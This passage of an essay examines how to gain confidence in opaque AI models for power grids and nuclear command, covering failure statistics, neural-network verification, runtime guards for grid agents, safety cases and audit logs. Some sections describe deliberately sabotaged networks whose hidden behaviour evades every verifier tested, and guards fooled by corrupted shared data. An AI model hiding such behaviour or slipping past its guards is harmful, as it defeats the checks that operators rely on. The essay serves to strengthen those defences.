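The 3,000 patients illustrate a general rule. If a system fails at random at an average rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT), which drops to 5 percent when rT reaches 3.0. An engineer who has seen no failure in T hours can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/T. To show that it is below r, she needs 3/r failure-free hours.

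Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, makes a similar calculation for a stricter target, one failure per 10 billion hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

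Phone makers can quickly collect enough operating hours to measure reliability statistically. If 100 million phones run the same software, they accumulate 3 billion hours in 30 hours. Statistics can therefore replace explanation most easily for phones, whose failures least need explaining.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar result for an observer with no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. The observer needs other grounds for confidence, such as an understanding of the design, to expect more.

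Finding and fixing faults doesn't help enough, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli used results from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first bug was removed to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after the 23rd bug was removed, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

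Simulation can get around part of this problem. The load-shedding network has to act only in emergencies, and a computer might simulate ten emergencies a second. At that rate, three million would take about three and a half days. If the network handled them all correctly, the engineers could say with 95 percent confidence that it would mishandle fewer than one in a million emergencies of the kind simulated.

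But real emergencies may differ in kind from the simulated ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made far more testing possible, but added that the main doubts then shift to whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether it evaluates the outputs correctly. If the simulator's engineers forgot that large motors briefly act as generators when a line disconnects, none of the three million simulated emergencies would include the event that blacked out 20,000 homes.

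The other way around the problem is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a computer system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99 percent confidence required 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, which was feasible. The target could be this modest because a simpler shutdown system without software served as a backup. UK nuclear industry guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

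### After one failure

If a system fails once in T hours, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 4.7/T, up from 3.0/T with no failures. (The 4.7 is the value of rT, where r is the failure rate, at which the chance of seeing at most one failure, e^(−rT)(1 + rT), falls to 5 percent.) Engineers can restore the old limit by running the system for another 58 percent of the original time without a further failure. On this arithmetic, an unexplained failure reduces confidence in a system but does not destroy it.

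However, the arithmetic assumes that everyone is willing to keep using a system with a known fault, and the nuclear regulator in Littlewood and Wright's case was not. If the shutdown system failed a test, the developers had to find and remove the fault, and the regulator would then count only demands handled since the repair. Littlewood and Wright argue that restarting the count can still be too lenient, because an early failure is a sign of poor quality. If the system failed on its 1,000th demand, their calculation would require another 5,635 demands without a failure, not 4,603.

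They also don't count the repair as an improvement, because the fault may have contributed very little to the failure rate and a bad repair can introduce a worse one. This applies to ordinary software as much as to a neural network, so an explanation doesn't automatically restore confidence, but it can keep some of the earlier evidence valid.

The first utility's investigator traced the wrong blackout to low voltage near large motors. Suppose the utility has 500 relays that had run for ten years, or about 44 million relay-hours, with only this one false trip. She adds the setting that blocks a trip when the voltage is abnormally low. If the voltage was normal for 99.9 percent of those hours, the relays would have behaved the same then with the new setting, which she can confirm by reading their logic. Almost all of the failure-free record therefore still counts, and the limit for normal conditions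 is again about 3.0/T. Low-voltage conditions need new tests, because the relays might now fail to trip in a real emergency.

A company could abuse this reasoning by explaining away every failure as a special case, dropping it from the statistics and continuing to claim a perfect record. The investigator's explanation is credible because she tested it on the bench and it identified other relays at risk. If an explanation fits only the failure it was written to explain, that failure should still be counted.

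The second utility has worse options. It can leave its network alone and accept the limit of 4.7/T, or retrain it and start counting again. It could also add the check that blocks load shedding at normal frequency without changing the network. This would preserve the network's record but would not prevent wrong decisions at low frequency.

Many records show that a system failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, which can make a hazardous system look safe. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene and can fail in either way. If assessors ignored the type of failure, a modest amount of further driving seemed to restore 95 percent confidence after one failure. When the analysis took the type into account, one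 version required about 1,000 times as much further evidence, and under another no amount would be enough.

The most extreme result arises because the assessors had allowed that the software might never make one of the two kinds of error. A single error of that kind rules this out, and a sufficiently pessimistic assessor can then attribute the earlier successes to luck. The method deliberately assumes the worst that the assessors' stated beliefs allow, so it shows how much confidence they can defend rather than how unreliable the software is. Salako and Muhammad also distinguish only false alarms from misses, which gives far less information than a root cause would.

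### When the model or its surroundings change

All these calculations assume that the system in use is the one engineers tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software, and calls for some new road tests of every version. Retraining creates a new version, and so does a patch to ordinary software, but an engineer can often show which functions the patch can affect.

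Even if a model stays the same, its past results become weaker evidence of how it will behave when its surroundings change. This problem is called distribution shift, and it occurs when the inputs a model receives in use no longer resemble those it was trained or tested on. Suppose several large data centres connect to a grid and all switch to backup power when the voltage dips. A neural network that controls load shedding may respond badly if it has never processed data from such a sudden loss of demand, and its ten years of good performance are little evidence of how it will respond. If a written rule controlled load shedding instead, an engineer could look up which measurements it uses and work out how the data centres would affect them.

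*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much old safety evidence still counts when operating conditions change. Its example is a self-driving car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Assuming 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter driving helped less and less, because it couldn't show whether summer was as safe. The paper leaves changes to the software, such as retraining, for later work.

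A long run without failures can also mean that conditions have been easy. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for the possibility that good conditions persist, confidence in the system rose with each success at first but eventually fell, because a very long perfect run fitted an unreliable system in a calm period better than they had assumed. Grid operators probably know this problem, since a decade of mild weather is little evidence of how a grid will perform in an ice storm.

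### Two alarms or one fault

Missile warning deals with rare events that have extreme consequences. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million on any given day. A hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The table shows the average results over 100 million days, of which 100 bring an attack.

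| What the officers see | Days with an attack | Days without one | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from the only system | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Alarms from two independent systems | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Alarms from two systems with a shared fault | 98 | 1,001 | about 9% |

With one system, almost every alarm is false because attacks are so rare. A second, independent system almost solves the problem, since both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. In the last row, a shared fault sets off both systems once in 100,000 days, or about once in 274 years. This fault is ten times rarer than either system's ordinary false alarms, yet it lowers the probability that an attack is real when both systems raise an alarm from near certainty to about one in eleven.

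Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. They would need 300,000 days, or about 821 years, without a joint false alarm to show by observation alone that such a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 days.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack. If a crisis raised it to one in 1,000 per day, one alarm from one system would mean about a 91 percent chance of attack. But a crisis might also increase false alarms by bringing more aircraft, missile tests and jamming, so the officers could not safely use the peacetime false-alarm rate.

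Butler and Finelli show that testers cannot safely infer that two systems are independent from never having seen them fail together. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, any two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch for 100 years and probably see no joint failure, even though the real rate was about 1,000 times higher than they thought.

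Giving the work to separate teams doesn't guarantee independence either. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

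It is hard to show that two systems fail independently, even when people can read their software. Engineers can at least look for code, data feeds and assumptions that the systems share, and remove what they find. With two opaque models, they can check whether the developers used the same training data, simulator or starting model, but not whether both models learned the same wrong cue. Both might mistake an unusual reflection of sunlight from clouds for a missile's exhaust, for example, if few of their training images showed such reflections. Engineers can run both models on difficult cases and count joint errors, which would reveal a strong correlation between their errors but could easily miss one that matters once in 274 years.

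The case for independence is stronger when sensors detect different physical signals. An infrared satellite detects a missile's heat, while a ground radar detects radio waves reflected off it, so sunlight on clouds that triggers a false alarm from the satellite shouldn't affect the radar. Feeding both sensors' data into one AI model removes part of this protection unless officers can still check each sensor directly, because a fault in the model can affect what they see from both.

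### Weapons with few flight tests

The United States already relies on a complex system that it can seldom test in full. According to the Nautilus Institute's analysis of a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the military first runs operational tests to estimate how reliably each type of weapon will work. It then runs enough tests every year to detect a drop of a specified size from the previous year's estimate. It is supposed to choose the weapons it tests at random from those in service. The numbers of tests and the required confidence levels are secret.

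In flight tests, a special assembly replaces the nuclear warhead. The military supplements the flights with ground and laboratory tests, including simulated launches in which Minuteman crews turn their keys but no missile leaves its silo. A database records every result in order, with the reasons for failures and for leaving any test out of the calculation.

Planners who want 95 percent confidence that a missile works at least 90 percent of the time need 29 successful tests in a row, which takes about seven years at four tests a year. For 99 percent reliability, they need 299 successes in a row, or about 75 years of testing. A few flights can therefore support a moderate claim that the weapon will work when ordered, which is the "always" half of the always/never rule. Because so few tests can't show that there will be no more than one accidental detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes, designers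 rely on barriers and switches that they can explain.

The chain of command is harder to test than the missile, and the military leaves it out of its figure for weapon reliability. In an example from the Nautilus Institute, a weapon works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, so together they succeed 76.5 percent of the time. The 2020 instruction also has no measures for the reliability of AI or for failures that affect several parts of the command system at once, though a newer version may exist.

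In 2019, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, gave the Senate a frank example of trust without explanation. He called the system that connected him to the nuclear forces resilient and reliable, and he had not lost contact with them once in 27 months. But the military had built the system some 50 years earlier through many different pathways, and he told the senators, "I really can't effectively explain that to you."

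By the rule of three, 27 months without a loss of contact is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 1.3 losses a year. The record also comes entirely from peacetime. The physicist Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, argued in 1987 that nobody could calculate a meaningful probability that communications would survive a nuclear attack, because satellites, aircraft and generators would fail and recover unpredictably. The change from peacetime to nuclear attack is an extreme form of distribution shift, and it would exist without any AI.

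### People and ordinary software are opaque too

Hyten's remark supports a serious objection to singling out neural networks. Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about ordinary software, decades before anyone considered using deep learning in airliners. Regulators approved such software even though nobody could show by testing that it met its targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

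Regulators also had evidence from reading the code and reviewing the design. The value of this evidence is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers who used IEC 61508 still could not agree on how much reliability to infer when a system's makers had followed the recommended practices. So nobody can say how much reliability a utility gives up when it replaces readable code with a neural network. But the utility does lose evidence that it could gather without waiting for failures, and testing can't replace that evidence for rare events.

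A system with good records and readable code can still have serious faults. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until January 15, 1990. That day, a fault in new software shared by many of AT&T's switches disrupted long-distance calls nationwide for about nine hours. Engineers then found the faulty code and corrected it.

People are harder to inspect than code. Hatherley and colleagues report the argument that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so a doctor has no more cause to worry about an opaque model than about a colleague. This is a fair criticism of anyone who demands perfect explanations only from machines. It also means a warning officer's account of why he doubted an alarm may be no more faithful than a language model's written reasoning.

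When the stakes are high, organisations require two people to act rather than rely on one person's explanation. This works as long as different people tend to make different mistakes. Ten copies of one model will all make the same mistake on the same input, and ten officers who watch the same screen after the same training may do nearly the same. A command could compare them by giving officers and models the same recorded and simulated alarms, then counting how often each is wrong and how often several are wrong on the same alarm.

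## What can be verified without understanding the whole model

Formal verification can check a neural network's behavior on every input in a range at once, including inputs nobody thought to try, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. A utility that instead tests its network on three million simulated emergencies knows nothing for certain about how the network will behave in the grid states in between.

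### A proof for two neurons

Most of the networks that engineers verify consist mainly of simple neurons called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. In symbols, it computes max(0, x). Consider a network with two ReLUs and two inputs, a and b, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1:

output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

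Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. An engineer could test a million pairs of inputs without trouble and still have infinitely many left. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can start by bounding each term separately:

1. The difference a − b is largest when a is 1 and b is 0, so the first term is at most 1.
2. The difference b − a is largest when b is 1 and a is 0, so the second term is also at most 1.
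3. The output is therefore at most 2.

This is true, but it doesn't prove the limit of 1.5. The bound is too loose because it adds up two maximums that need opposite inputs and can't occur together. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If a is at least b, the second term is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a is below b, the first term is 0 and the output is b − a, which is again at most 1.

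Every input falls into one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 1, and the limit of 1.5 holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0.

Splitting each input range in half would also have worked. If a and b are both between 0 and 0.5, for example, neither term can exceed 0.5, so the output is at most 1. The other three combinations of halves give the same limit. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a leading tool that uses this method. The tool bounds the output over a whole range of inputs, splits the range if the bound is too loose, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

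This small network computes how far apart a and b are, but nobody needs to know that to prove the limit, which makes the method attractive for opaque models. The drawback is that each ReLU that could be either positive or zero can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰. Verification is practical only because good bounds usually show whether most of the neurons are positive or zero without splitting them into cases.

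### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of advice takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks that give similar advice and together need less than three megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes in five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are to carry on or to turn gently or sharply to the left or right.

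Guy Katz and colleagues described their verifier in *Reluplex* (2017) and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires the network to advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Across all the properties and networks, the verifier found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and it ran out of time on five cases. Checking a single property on 41 networks took about 110 hours.

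Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the property that the advice to carry on should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers reported that this behaviour was later found to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A verifier can find a mismatch between a network and its specification, but people have to decide which of the two is wrong, and that requires some understanding of the system.

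Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, within the limit of 116 seconds per case. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall in the competition. Two people built it in two months, mostly by instructing Anthropic's Claude.

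The aircraft could still collide even if all ten properties held, because each property covers one piece of advice at one moment, whereas a collision depends on a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole series under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards second by second from near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, and found that some could have begun with the aircraft far apart. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, they proved that a version that rounds the networks' inputs is safe.

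### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof in ordinary mathematics assumes exact numbers, but computers round. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1. *Reluplex* describes using this kind of arithmetic to check the ACAS Xu networks faster, and acknowledges that the steps taken to limit rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

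Later research showed that the problem is real in other networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted what a verifier had reported as proved. More careful arithmetic in the verifier only partly solves this. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the verifier then proves something about an ideal network with exact numbers, while the network in use still rounds and, on parallel hardware, may add the same numbers in a different order each time. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appeared only with a certain precision or order of addition, and every verifier they tested missed it.

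These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an unsabotaged network as small as the example with a and b, rounding errors would be tiny compared with the gap between the proved maximum of 1 and the limit of 1.5. But a utility can't assume that a network it buys from a supplier is free of sabotage, and a nuclear command certainly can't. They would have to choose specific hardware and a set order of calculation, and then verify the network as it runs under those conditions. Szász and colleagues mention another possible solution, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error.

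Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a utility could run several verifiers that use different methods and investigate any disagreement.

### Proofs for power-grid networks

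Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first method for verifying neural networks used in power grids. Their networks judged whether a state of the grid was safe, for example whether the grid would survive the loss of any one element. They used model grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. For a given state, they could prove that the network's answer would stay the same throughout a range of similar states. Within that range, the proof rules out the network calling one state safe and an almost identical one unsafe for no physical reason, but it doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

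*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) covers power grids with up to 793 buses. Its neural networks replace a slow calculation of the cheapest way to run the power plants without overloading anything. A binary search is used to find the worst violation a network could cause. Suppose it is already known that the network can't overload a certain line by more than 80 MW. The verifier tries to prove that the overload never exceeds 40 MW. If it succeeds, it tries 20 MW next, and if it finds a counterexample, it tries 60 MW. If it runs out of time, the last proved limit stands.

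The ceilings hold for every combination of loads in the chosen range of 60 to 100 percent of the usual values. They were higher than the worst violations found in 5,000 test cases, partly because tests tend to miss the worst inputs. Giraud and colleagues lowered the ceilings by training the networks to keep the verifier's estimate of the worst violation small. In one design, this cut the ceilings on violations of the generators' power limits by at least 55 percent.

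But proving a limit on how large violations can be is weaker than proving there are none. For the same design, the proofs did not rule out generator voltages going outside their limits by up to 10 percent of the normal voltage on some grids. That is a lot, since operators often try to keep the voltage within about 5 percent of normal.

The comparison of two designs also shows that a network can be easier to verify but worse in other ways. In one design, the network sets the generators' output and an ordinary program calculates the rest, so supply and demand always match. The verifier can't trace the calculation through that program, so the proofs cover the generators but not the power lines. In the other, the network predicts the voltage at every bus. The verifier can check everything, but the predictions don't quite balance supply and demand.

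The 2026 competition included grid networks with up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, about as many inputs as the load-shedding network has. The best tool settled 68 of the 69 cases, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for six. Each case allowed the loads to vary only around one known pattern, so covering a year of operation would take many more proofs. The largest network, which recognised images, had 138 million parameters. The best tool settled all 18 cases for it, but these covered only small changes to particular pictures.

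So the size of the load-shedding network probably wouldn't prevent useful proofs. Proving properties of large language models is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that nobody can feasibly prove a property for every text up to even a modest length, unless the texts have structure that the proof can use. So far, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has proved bounds on one mechanism in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters.

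### "Do not misread an attack"

It is easy to specify that a network must not cut off customers while the frequency is above 59.5 Hz, but much harder to specify that a warning model must not misread an attack. The second specification would have to state, in terms of the model's inputs, which sensor readings mean an attack and which don't. As with runways in pictures, nobody can write that down completely.

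Engineers could still prove narrower properties, such as that the model never reports an attack when no sensor registers a signal, or that its answer for a particular image stays the same if the brightness of each pixel changes by 1 percent. These proofs would rule out some absurd failures, but they would not show whether a bright spot is a missile's exhaust or sunlight on a cloud.

Correct detection wouldn't be enough either. On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the news had not reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose officers opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The radars had worked properly, but the crews also needed to know why someone had launched the rocket, and nothing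 in the radar data could have shown that.

### Guards that check each action

Engineers can often prove useful properties of a system without examining the network, by limiting what its outputs can do. One way to do this is with a runtime guard, a simple, separately checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs while the system runs.

Suppose the utility with the neural network adds three short rules. The network can't cut off anyone while the frequency is above 59.5 Hz. It can never cut off more than a fixed amount of load. If the frequency stays below 59.3 Hz for a tenth of a second, conventional relays cut off customers whether or not the network has acted. An engineer can read the code and prove that it enforces these rules, and the proof remains valid when the utility retrains the network.

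The last rule matters because a guard that only blocks actions can also cause a blackout, by stopping the network from cutting load in a real emergency. The guard therefore needs a fallback action for when it blocks the network's choice.

For slower decisions, a guard can check the physics of each proposed action. This is especially useful for AI agents built on language models. As *TwinGridShield* (2026) points out, an agent's command can have the correct format and still cut off part of the network or overload a line. A guard against this would work roughly as follows:

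1. The agent proposes an action, such as opening a particular switch.
2. The guard makes the change in a copy of the grid model.
3. An ordinary power-flow program calculates the new voltages and flows.
4. The guard compares them with the limits and checks that every area still has a supply.
5. It then carries out the action, blocks it, or refers it to an operator.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that tests its plans on a copy of the network in much this way. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that the language model never calculate physical quantities itself, and that a check confirm every number in the agent's answer comes from a trusted program. Such a check can't make the agent's stated reasons faithful, but an operator would at least know that the figures were not invented.

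A guard can approve an unsafe action if its data is wrong. Suppose a city uses 600 MW, supplied through two identical lines that can each carry 400 MW. If an agent proposes taking one line out of service, the guard calculates that the other would have to carry 600 MW and blocks the action. But if a faulty meter shows that the city is using only 350 MW, the guard relies on that reading and approves the same proposal.

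This is a common-cause failure, like the shared fault behind two false alarms. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviewed earlier projects on the safety of AI agents for grids and found that none had corrupted the data that both the agent and its guard relied on. In the example, the guard could have caught the error by also reading the meters on the two lines, which would have shown 300 MW each.

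Designers also have to know which checks to include. Explaining failures in conventional equipment can help them find these checks and make opaque models safer. The low reading near the factory motors would have caused a guard that checked only frequency to make an error. The investigator who explained that blackout found that a voltage check was missing, and any utility could now add one to a guard around a neural network.

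### Using AI to write the software

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues for using AI to write control software rather than letting an opaque model control anything. In one version of the proposal, a neural network first learns a task. Other AI tools then work out what it has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but a short program that people can inspect can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

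The labor required to write proofs used to be a strong objection to this plan. Specialists needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs first.

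The proofs covered security properties. For example, one showed that certain test programs could not crash with a memory error. Some proofs applied only to inputs up to a certain size. These proofs are valuable, but a program without memory errors can still cut power to the wrong city, so someone also has to specify what the program should do for the grid.

For load shedding, physics supplies much of the specification. When generation falls short, the frequency drops at a rate that depends on the size of the shortage:

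shortage = (2 × H × S ÷ 60) × rate of fall

Here S is the capacity of the running generators in megawatts, the rate is how fast the frequency is falling in hertz per second, and 60 is the normal frequency in hertz. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full output. If S is 50,000 MW, H is 4 seconds and the frequency is falling by 0.15 Hz per second, the shortage is 1,000 MW.

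An AI could write a short program that estimates a power shortage and cuts off blocks of customers until it has covered the estimate. The AI could also prove that the program never overshoots the estimate by more than one block. If the program cut off customers by mistake, an investigator could recalculate the decision by hand and list the other conditions that would lead to the same mistake. But like any readable model, the program might cut off more customers than a neural network would.

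The proof would still depend on assumptions about the grid. Suppose solar farms, which have no spinning parts, replace many conventional plants, and H falls from 4 to 2 seconds. Losing 1,000 MW now makes the frequency fall by 0.3 Hz per second. If nobody has updated H, the program estimates a shortage of 2,000 MW and cuts off twice as many customers as necessary, even though the code behaves exactly as proved.

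*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) allows for this problem. It describes a guarantee as having three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right. In the load-shedding program, H is part of the world model.

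Critics can fairly object that nobody has a good enough world model for many of the tasks people want AI to do. Engineers have good models of generators and lines, though they could leave the factory motors out of a world model as easily as out of a simulator. They have no comparable models of a crowded street or a foreign government's intentions. I expect proved code to replace opaque models first in jobs like load shedding and last in jobs like judging an attack.

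A written world model is useful even when it is imperfect, because the utility can measure H every hour and raise an alarm if it leaves the assumed range. A neural network trained on old simulations might depend on the same assumption without anyone knowing.

### Safety cases and complete logs

No single proof or test covers everything, so engineers in several industries combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the load-shedding network, the argument might depend on five claims:

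| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network can't cut off customers above 59.5 Hz | Proof about the guard |
| The guard receives the true frequency | Separate meters and bench tests |
| The network cuts off a suitable amount in an emergency | Simulated emergencies |
| The simulator behaves like the real grid | Comparison with recorded disturbances |
| Operators can switch to conventional relays | Regular drills |

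An outside auditor can look for the weakest claim, which here is probably the one about the simulator. After a failure, the utility can see which claim was false and which others relied on it.

A safety case can also become a formality that misses serious dangers. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An outside adviser had approved the aircraft's recent safety case, which missed the danger that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved in the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Auditors therefore need the time, access and authority to reject a safety case, and a reason to look for mistakes in it.

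Auditors and investigators also need to know what the system did. Al-Refai and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, records of each version of a system's rules, and ways for people to override it. A log can be made tamper-evident by giving each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later code. For each decision, a utility should record the inputs, the version of the network, its output, the guard's response, what the equipment did and whether anyone intervened.

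It should also record the hardware and numerical settings, because rounding differences might change the output if an investigator reran the network on another machine. Storage limits don't justify leaving things out, since recording 400 measurements ten times a second takes less than three gigabytes a day.

### What nuclear safeguards can verify

As a safeguard, US warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. Engineers can prove that a program displays "confirmed" only if both sensors report tracks that match in time and place. They can also trace the equipment, data links and software to see whether the two systems share any part. An AI model that processes both feeds would count as a shared part.

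If both sensors agree, officers can be fairly sure that something is flying. They still don't know what it carries or why someone launched it, and the Norwegian rocket might well have passed a two-sensor test. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, because a ground radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

Human authorisation is easier to specify. The code in a launch system is ordinary software, so engineers could prove that it never sends a launch signal without a valid order and the required human actions. They could also prove that no output from an AI model can count as one of those actions. These proofs would verify that people gave the order, but not that they had good reasons for it.

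The Federation of American Scientists warns in its memo on assessing AI risks that people may also defer to the AI until they only watch it decide. Commanders could measure this in exercises by planting false assessments and counting how often officers challenge them, but they could not easily run enough of these exercises with a president.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no agreed US method for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. They were more concerned about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people have time to check. Some also doubted that AI would give leaders more time, because fast analysis could encourage faster decisions on all sides.

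Independent fail-safe reviews have the widest scope. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, periodic reviews meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Reviewers with full access could list every use of AI, look for data and suppliers that several systems share, and observe whether crews follow the rules. This would be a large job, since US nuclear command has more than 200 component systems. The reviewers would also need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

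Reviewers can find a missing safeguard, but they can't show that a warning model fails less than once in a thousand years. Their findings also go out of date when a supplier updates the model, so a review once in a generation would not be enough. Because much of the evidence must stay secret, the public would have to rely on the reviewers' independence.

### The evidence each use would need

The workshop participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and more in planning, targeting and decision support. The Federation of American Scientists recommends keeping AI out of launch authority. The participants placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses as long as it relies on programmed rules. That seems too relaxed, since NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 involved no machine learning. Warning systems therefore need more evidence in the table below than the participants' ranking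 would suggest.

| Use | Evidence it would need | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand | At least a year of measured errors, and an alarm if they grow | Unprecedented weather and new kinds of customer |
| Predicting repairs | Records of missed faults and false warnings, and continued routine inspections | Faults too rare to appear in the records |
| Advising grid operators | A power-flow check of each recommendation with separate data, trials with deliberately wrong advice, and complete logs | Whether operators will still check after years of good advice |
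| Cutting off customers automatically | Proved limits, a conventional fallback, simulated emergencies, a comparison with readable code, and an audited safety case | Emergencies missing from the simulator |
| Filtering missile tracks | Proof that the filter can label a track but never hide it, tests for errors shared with other systems, and direct access to each sensor | Performance in a real attack |
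| Assessing an attack for a leader | Sources that analysts can check, a separate human assessment, exercises with planted errors, and regular fail-safe reviews | The opponent's intentions |
| Deciding to launch | No existing test or proof would be enough; engineers should instead prove that AI cannot issue or authorise an order | Whether the person who decides is right |
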